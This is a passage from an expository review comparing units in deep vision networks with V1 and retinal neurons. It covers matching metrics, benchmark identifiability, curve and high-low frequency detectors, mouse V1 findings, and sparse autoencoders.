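| $[x]_+$, $[-x]_+$ | $[x]_+$, $\lvert x\rvert$ | 1 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
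| $[x]_+$, $[-x]_+$ | $x$, $\lvert x\rvert$ | 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| $[x]_+$, $[x]_+$ | $[x]_+$, $[-x]_+$ | 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 0.27 |

The last row could describe a cortex without opposite pairs and a network that has them. Every neuron has a perfect match in the network, so regression and semi-matching both give perfect scores. Only one-to-one matching gives the network a much lower score for its extra dark-left unit.

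Strict one-to-one matching requires equal numbers of neurons and units, which recordings rarely provide. Khosla and Williams's soft matching lets each neuron's weight be split among several units, as long as every neuron has the same total weight and every unit receives the same total. If cortex had equal numbers of light-left and dark-left cells and a network had three light-left units for every dark-left one, the score would be 0.63. If the network also had equal numbers of both types, the score would be 1, however many copies of each it had. Soft matching therefore tests whether the two populations have the same mix of polarities, not whether individual cells have exact opposites.

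With this measure, Khosla and Williams found that the tuning of individual units recurs across networks, and across brains, more than chance would predict, even in deep layers. This is evidence against the view that only the geometry of the whole population matters. One reason single units might matter is that a ReLU acts on each unit separately, so rotating the signals before it changes the output.

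### Can a score identify the right model?

Researchers often use prediction scores to choose between theories of the brain. Brain-Score, a public benchmark, ranks networks by how well a regression on their units' responses predicts recordings from several visual areas. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, found that very different architectures scored almost the same in areas beyond V1. In V1, the three best models were all VOneNets, whose first stage uses Gabor filters with parameters taken from macaque recordings. The benchmark could therefore detect an advantage of built-in V1 tuning over filters learned from photographs.

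Han and colleagues tested whether such scores can identify an architecture by replacing the brain with a network whose design they knew. They recorded 3,000 units from a layer of this target network and tested which of six candidate networks predicted them best. The candidates included convolutional networks, a transformer and CORnet-S, which has recurrent connections that feed a layer's output back into it. One candidate always had the same architecture as the target, but was usually trained from a different starting point. The responses had no noise, so the test was easier than any with real neurons.

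Regression scored the correct architecture highest for most target layers, but it scored a wrong one higher for several layers in three networks. For example, CORnet-S, which has recurrent connections, scored highest for some layers of ResNet18, which has none. A physiologist relying on these scores would have wrongly inferred that the target had recurrent connections. CKA ranked the correct architecture first in every case tested, though some wrong ones came close. The type of image also affected how clearly each score separated the correct architecture from the wrong ones.

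*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) ran a related test on a simulated zebrafish with a known circuit. A search guided by a large language model found models that predicted held-out activity extremely well but failed on new kinds of stimuli. Giving the search information about the circuit's wiring helped it recover the real mechanism. The paper recommends judging models on stimuli unlike those in the training set.

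Some V1 models have passed tests of this kind. Cadena's model predicted responses to photographs about equally well after training only on textures, including some that look more like noise than a scene. The cat models, which were fitted to photographs, predicted how responses to gratings change with stripe width, accounting for 58 percent of the variance on average in 39 neurons.

Regression remains useful even if it can't identify a mechanism. If a weighted sum of a layer's units predicts a neuron's response, the layer contains the information in that response, in a form that one further stage could read out. Han and colleagues accept that high predictive accuracy is valuable for applications. One-to-one matching can also be too strict, since by that standard many units in Li and colleagues' networks would fail as models of a twin network. Cadena and colleagues conclude more broadly that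 training on object recognition produces better features for predicting V1 responses than hand-designed filter banks do, but they acknowledge that responses alone may not determine the circuit that produces them.

The most useful new stimuli for testing polarity would be photographs and their negatives. If all the edges in a test favoured one polarity, $x$ would never be negative, and $[x]_+$ and $|x|$ would be indistinguishable. Ordinary photographs contain both polarities but rarely the same edge in both. By showing each photograph with its negative, researchers could measure how much each neuron's response changes, then use one-to-one matching on those responses to test whether the network has a unit that changes in the same way.

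## When a match supports a claim about what a unit computes

Suppose a unit in a network's first layer shares a V1 simple cell's orientation, bandwidth and phase, and the two respond almost identically to a long series of photographs and their negatives. This match supports the claim that the unit and the cell respond alike to the stimuli in the experiment. People commonly go further and conclude that the unit detects edges, which adds claims about how it responds to other images, how it produces its response and what later layers do with its output. That conclusion also assumes that the simple cell detects edges, which is an interpretation of the cell's tuning.

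### From similar tuning to edge detection

In the first layer, the weights and bias determine the response to every possible image, so anyone can calculate how a unit responds to an untested image, whereas any such claim about a neuron is a prediction. Deeper units are harder to predict. The second-layer AlexNet unit that resembled a V4 neuron lost the resemblance when the shapes were shifted by 13 pixels. In InceptionV1, the tuning of one unit in the mixed4a layer suggests that it detects upward-facing curves, but it also has puzzling responses at two other angles. The photographs that excite it show the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, so "tilted circle" describes it better than "curve".

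Knowing a unit's exact weights isn't enough to establish that it detects edges. A filter three pixels high and two wide, with +1 in the left column and −1 in the right, gives an output of 1 for an edge at a third of full contrast. It gives the same output for a single white pixel in the left column on a black background. How strongly that output indicates an edge depends on how often each pattern occurs. If faint edges are a hundred times as common as isolated white pixels, an output of 1 is good evidence of an edge. Calling the unit an edge detector is therefore partly a claim about the images it receives.

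The same tuning can also come from different mechanisms. A simple cell's selectivity probably depends in part on push-pull inhibition from other neurons, while a unit can be selective using only its own negative weights. If so, silencing the inhibitory neurons should broaden the cell's tuning, but the same experiment can't be done on the unit because it has no separate inhibitory neurons to silence.

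A unit's tuning also doesn't show how later layers use its output. If a unit responds to edges that are lighter on the left, a later unit that receives its signal might depend on which side is lighter, ignore that difference, or average over many edges to measure texture. In the texture case, the network would not use the signal as evidence of an edge at any particular place.

### Many objectives lead to Gabor filters

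The strongest objection to inferring much from a resemblance is that many different methods and tasks can produce Gabor-like filters, including sparse coding, ICA, video prediction, tracking small displacements and object recognition. If V1 had evolved for any one of these purposes, its simple cells might look much as they do.

Suppose a researcher considers it equally likely that V1 evolved for object recognition or for sparse coding, and that these hypotheses predict Gabor-like receptive fields with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90. Seeing such fields raises the probability of the object-recognition hypothesis from 50 percent to only 51 percent. An observation that the two hypotheses predict with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 would raise it from 50 percent to 80 percent.

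An excess of opposite-polarity pairs could be more informative than Gabor shapes about how a system represents signed quantities, though it would not show what the system is for. ICA and ordinary sparse coding produce Gabor shapes but gain nothing from having both a filter and its opposite, whereas a rectifying network with few units benefits from having both.

Some training objectives produce few edge detectors, which weakens the objection. The video network that learned to reproduce the current frame developed hardly any simple units, and the AlexNet trained on unlabelled photographs learned mostly colour filters. The objection also concerns why a filter exists, so it does not cast doubt on the claim that a first-layer unit computes a weighted difference in light across a boundary. The weights show this directly.

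A related dispute concerns whole networks. In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) challenge the view that deep networks are the best models of biological vision. They trace this view to findings that networks classify photographs more accurately than other models and better predict people's errors and brain responses. They argue that networks often rival human accuracy with very different strategies, and they want researchers to test specific psychological hypotheses. Experiments that change one property of the photographs at a time can show which property produced a high score, which can't be determined from a score on varied photographs alone.

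The published answers differ on how serious the problem is. Wichmann and colleagues (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, accept that current networks fail many psychological tests, including tests of global shape and the Gestalt principles by which people group parts into wholes. But they expect many limitations to be temporary, since networks used to rely on texture and some now favour shape much as people do. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, report that networks match human strategies less well as they become larger and more accurate. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) defend large, flexible models as a general framework that still leaves room for studying individual phenomena. In their reply, Bowers and colleagues say that almost everyone expects networks to be important for modelling human vision,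 but that researchers still disagree about how to evaluate the correspondences.

Much of this dispute does not bear on first-layer filters, because a network that relies on texture and one that relies on shape can both start with edge filters. A first-layer match with V1 is therefore poor evidence that a network recognises objects as people do. Finding that the network doesn't recognise them that way also gives little reason to doubt the match.

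### Convergence as evidence

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that similar features and circuits form across different models and tasks, a claim they call universality and describe as speculative. If very different objectives lead to the same Gabor filters, the likely cause is something they share, and the obvious candidate is the structure of natural images. On this view, the resemblance between networks and V1 reveals little about V1's purpose, but it suggests that local, oriented contrast is worth measuring for almost any visual purpose.

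The strength of this argument depends on how independent the examples are. Ten networks trained on ImageNet share their photographs, their small local filters and much of their preprocessing, so they provide much less evidence than ten independent examples would. V1 is a more valuable example because it developed without ImageNet and probably without the networks' learning algorithm. Researchers could test whether the images cause oriented filters by training networks with several objectives on images without extended edges. If oriented filters still appeared, the architecture or the learning method would be a better explanation than the images.

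Universality is also more plausible for kinds of features than for individual units. AlexNets trained from different starting points all learned edge filters, but some filters in one network had no close counterpart in another. Natural images could also lead a system to learn oriented filters without leading it to learn them in opposite pairs, since the need for pairs depends on how the system processes the filters' output.

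### How researchers tested curve detectors

The most thorough case for what particular units compute is that ten units in InceptionV1's mixed3b layer detect curves, each at its own preferred orientation. Researchers at OpenAI spent months checking that "curve detector" was the right description.

In one test, researchers showed the units synthetic drawings of curves with many orientations and radii. The best drawings produced responses up to 24 standard deviations above a unit's average for photographs. The units tolerated a wide range of radii and were largely indifferent to colour and brightness. Angles excited them less than curves did, and rounding off the angles increased the response. One weakness was that barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could change a response by several standard deviations.

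They also studied photographs spanning one unit's whole range of responses. One researcher sorted more than 800 image patches by hand without seeing how strongly the unit had responded. Patches with strong responses reliably contained curves, and those with weaker responses often contained flat or misaligned curves. The patches that pushed the unit furthest below its threshold contained curves turned by more than 45 degrees.

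However, the unit rarely responds strongly. After the researchers adjusted for how common each level of response is, most patches labelled as curves produced little or no response. They attributed this at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of curves, so they also weighted each response by its size. For example, if a unit outputs 1 for 9 percent of patches and 20 for 1 percent, the rare strong responses supply 69 percent of its total output. By this measure, patches labelled as curves or imperfect curves supplied 55 percent of the real unit's output. Many of the other patches turned out to contain faint curves, but the unit may still have a second function.

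Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, then worked out from the weights how earlier line and edge units combine to produce the curve units. They checked this explanation by setting the weights of a new network by hand, and its curve units approximated the learned ones on drawings across a range of orientations and radii. An explanation that left out an essential step should have failed this test. But the two sets of units may still differ on photographs, where the learned units show behavior that has not been fully explained, such as a preference for short lines perpendicular to the curve.

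### Applying the checks to an opposite-polarity pair

The corresponding claim about a pair of units with opposite polarity is that together they signal how strong an edge is and which side is lighter. Each check could produce evidence against this claim.

| Check | Test on the pair | Result against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic stimuli | Show edges of both polarities, bars, spots and gratings | A bar or grating excites the units much more than any edge of the same contrast, or both units prefer the same polarity |
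| Natural images | Label patches from across the range of responses without seeing the responses | Strong responses come mostly from textures or spots |
| Incoming weights | Compare all three colour grids and the biases | Some colours do not reverse, or one unit's bias keeps it almost always silent |
| Later use | Compare the weights that later units give to the two outputs | Every later unit gives both outputs the same weight |
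| Rebuilding | Replace the filters with a Gabor function and its negative, without retraining | Later responses or accuracy change substantially |

A first-layer unit's weights determine its response to every input, so synthetic stimuli add little. Photographs add information about which of the possible inputs the unit actually receives.

The check on later use needs some arithmetic. Let $z$ be the first filter's linear response, and suppose a later unit gives the two outputs weights of $u$ and $v$. Their combined contribution is

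$$u[z]_+ + v[-z]_+ = \frac{u-v}{2}\,z + \frac{u+v}{2}\,|z|$$

The term in $z$ preserves the edge's polarity, which the term in $|z|$ discards. Weights of 0.8 and 0.6 give coefficients of 0.1 on $z$ and 0.7 on $|z|$, so that unit's response depends little on polarity. Weights of 0.8 and −0.6 swap the two coefficients. If every later unit gave the pair equal weights, the network could still use the pair to detect edges, but not to signal their polarity. Shang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.37 between the two sets of weights in a CReLU network, which suggests a mixture of uses.

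Deleting a unit shows what the network loses without it, whereas the weights show only what a connection could do. If a later unit responds to both polarities because it adds the pair's outputs, setting the dark-left output to zero should remove the later unit's response to dark-left edges but not to light-left ones. If nothing changes, other units must carry the same information, and the pair matters less than its weights suggest.

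The ConvNeXt experiment that replaced every depthwise filter with one of eight fixed shapes was a rebuilding test of this kind. Accuracy fell by 6.3 percentage points without retraining, so the idealised shapes preserved most, but not all, of the filters' contribution to accuracy.

Physiologists can also test V1 cells with drawings and photographs, but reading a cell's incoming connections requires electron microscopy of the same tissue, and tracing its influence requires following its output to other neurons. Nobody can yet replace a V1 circuit with a handmade version. Claims about what V1 cells compute therefore usually rest on fewer checks than the claim about curve detectors.

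### High-low frequency detectors in networks and mice

Finding an unexpected feature in one system and then something like it in another can be more informative than confirming a familiar resemblance. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) describes fifteen units in InceptionV1's mixed3a layer that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse or smooth patterns on the other. One of them responds to a hummingbird's sharp head feathers against a blurred background. The units' preferred directions cover the full circle, so some respond to fine detail on the left and others to fine detail on the right, much as edge filters come in both polarities.

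The incoming weights explain the tuning. One group of earlier units responds to fine textures and another to coarse ones. A detector has positive weights from the fine-texture group on one side of its receptive field and negative weights on the other, and the reverse for the coarse-texture group. Schubert and colleagues confirmed the grouping with non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of weights by a few recurring patterns. They found similar detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet, in each case about 30 percent of the way through the network.

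They also traced where the outputs go. Of the 20 next-layer units most strongly connected to these detectors, eight help detect boundaries. One vertical-boundary unit has strong positive weights from both fine-left and fine-right detectors, so it responds whichever side has the finer texture. A second-layer unit in InceptionV1 adds up opposite Gabor filters in the same way.

Five years later, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, reported a similar preference in mouse V1, though they had not set out to look for the network feature. They recorded neurons while mice viewed 5,100 photographs, trained a network to predict the responses, and then used it to generate 20 images for each neuron. The images had to differ from one another as much as possible while each kept at least 85 percent of the neuron's highest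 predicted response. Whatever stayed the same across the 20 images was presumably what the neuron required. When the team showed the images to the same mice, the neurons responded on average 75 percent as strongly as they did to their best image.

Many neurons had a receptive field in two parts. One part responded only to a fixed pattern, while the other responded to almost any piece of a particular texture. Images built from this description produced 86 percent of the response that the 20 original images did. Images in which the texture varied across the whole field produced only 31 percent. In about three quarters of the neurons, the texture part preferred finer detail than the fixed part.

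To test whether this arrangement suits boundaries, the researchers took photographs of birds and filled the bird and the background with gratings. Their model predicted that 99 percent of the neurons would respond more strongly to an image with a boundary than to a single grating, while most simulated simple and complex cells responded more strongly to the single grating. The 99 percent figure still needs to be confirmed in animals.

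The researchers made no assumptions about network features, so it is unlikely that they found the resemblance because they expected it. Their predictive model is itself a convolutional network and could have imposed its own structure. The evidence against this is that the images worked in living mice, other model designs produced similar images, and separate electrode recordings gave similar results. But nobody appears to have shown the same images to the InceptionV1 detectors and the mouse neurons and compared their responses. The features also differ in that the mouse neurons require a particular pattern on the coarse side, while the network's detectors respond to coarse patterns in general.

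*Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, suggested in its abstract that universal visual representations govern both biological and artificial systems. The 2026 abstract omits this, and the discussion says only that the feature may be common to both. The more cautious wording fits the evidence better.

In the mouse study, Ding and colleagues also examined incoming connections, which few studies do. They used recordings and electron microscopy of the same tissue to study 706 connected pairs of V1 neurons. They measured how much each neuron's preferred images could vary, on a scale where an ideal simple cell scores 0 and an ideal complex cell scores 1. Receiving neurons scored 0.16 higher on average than the neurons that fed them, but the difference was 0.14 for pairs whose branches ran close together without connecting. The connections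 therefore account for little of the increase, so the result only weakly supports the idea that V1 builds tolerant cells from more selective ones.

### Predicting neurons that the model never saw

Studies of the retina have compared a model's hidden units with neurons that were not used to fit the model. In *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes* (2023), Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues trained a three-layer network to predict the responses of salamander ganglion cells, which carry the retina's output to the brain. They then compared the units in the network's first two layers with 43 interneurons recorded from other retinas. Interneurons lie between the light receptors and the ganglion cells.

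Researchers paired each interneuron with the most similar of the model's 16 types of hidden unit, rather than with a weighted sum of units, as regression would. The best matches had correlations about as high as the best matches between recorded interneurons. Picking the best of 16 raises the correlation by chance, but the comparison between interneurons also used best matches. Models that started from different random weights developed similar hidden units, so the result did not depend on one particular set of starting weights.

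The comparison also distinguished a preference for light from a preference for dark. Maheswaranathan and colleagues used each unit's signal before the threshold, where negative values survive, so a light-preferring unit would correlate negatively with a dark-preferring cell. Most of the interneurons preferred dark, so the study tested the model's light-preferring units less thoroughly. The researchers do not claim that each layer corresponds to one class of cell. Their result builds on an earlier finding by Maheswaranathan, Kastner and colleagues that the hidden parts of a simpler retina model resembled bipolar cells, a class of interneuron (*Inferring hidden structure in multilayered neural circuits*, 2018).

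The 2023 model also shows that a model can match neurons well and still lack one of their computations. It reproduced several known effects that its training had not explicitly included, such as the way ganglion cells anticipate a moving bar. But it could not distinguish an object moving against its background from a shift of the whole scene, as real ganglion cells can. Its training images had jittered as a whole and contained no separately moving objects. Models trained on films of swimming fish could make the distinction.

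The hidden units can also suggest mechanisms. When one flash is left out of a regular series, ganglion cells fire a burst at about the time it was due. The researchers calculated how much each hidden unit contributed to the model's burst and traced the burst to three types of unit. A smaller model with only three pathways reproduced the main features of the effect. This supports their explanation of how the model produces the burst, and physiologists can now test whether the retina works the same way.

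A similar experiment could address the dispute over complex cells. Researchers could fit a network to the responses of complex cells alone, then compare its hidden units with simple cells recorded in other animals. If Hubel and Wiesel's scheme is right, the hidden units might resemble simple cells of several phases, including opposite ones. Other hidden circuits could predict the same responses, so they would need to repeat the fit from many starting points.

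### Matching features instead of units

These comparisons assume that the single unit is the right thing to match. But a network can also represent a feature by a combination of units, and one unit can take part in representing several unrelated features. Interpretability researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for such combinations. If $x$ is the list of a layer's outputs at one position in an image, a sparse autoencoder approximates it as

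$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant, each feature $d_i$ is a fixed combination of units, and $f_i(x)$ is the non-negative strength of that feature in the image. Training rewards an accurate approximation and penalises large strengths, so only a few features are active at once. The autoencoder usually has several times as many features as the layer has units.

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1's five early layers. Some features closely matched the known curve units, while others responded to curves at orientations in the gaps between those units. Gorton also examined a unit that responds to curves at two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each curve and one for both. Increasing the sparsity penalty weakened the double-curve feature and strengthened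 the single ones, which fits Gorton's suspicion that the autoencoder had produced the double-curve feature by mistake. Gorton describes the work as a very early report and offers examples rather than a systematic survey.

Features that fill the gaps between units' preferred orientations may not correspond to separate detectors in the network. Suppose two units prefer curves at 0° and 40°, and a curve at 20° activates each at 0.7. Describing this response with one feature per unit takes a total strength of 1.4, while a single feature midway between them takes only 0.99. The penalty on total strength therefore favours adding a 20° feature, even if the network represents orientation only by the relative activity of the two units.

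Later units could show whether the network treats the 20° curve as a distinct feature. A unit with a weight of 1 from each curve unit and a threshold of 1 would output 0.4 for the 20° curve and 0 for a curve that produced 1 in one curve unit and 0 in the other. Finding such units would support the claim that the network uses the combination as a separate feature.

Sparse autoencoders are a poor way to count opposite-polarity pairs, because they split any signed quantity into two opposite features. So they could find opposite features in both a network and V1 even if neither had an excess of opposite units or cells.

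Autoencoders may be more useful for testing whether two systems contain the same features. Researchers could record the responses of many V1 neurons to photographs at once, show a network the same photographs, and train autoencoders with the same settings on both sets of responses. They would have to add realistic noise to the network's responses, and repeat the training because the features depend partly on the settings and starting point. Matching the resulting features one to one could reveal an edge signal spread across many neurons, even if no single neuron resembled the network's edge detector.
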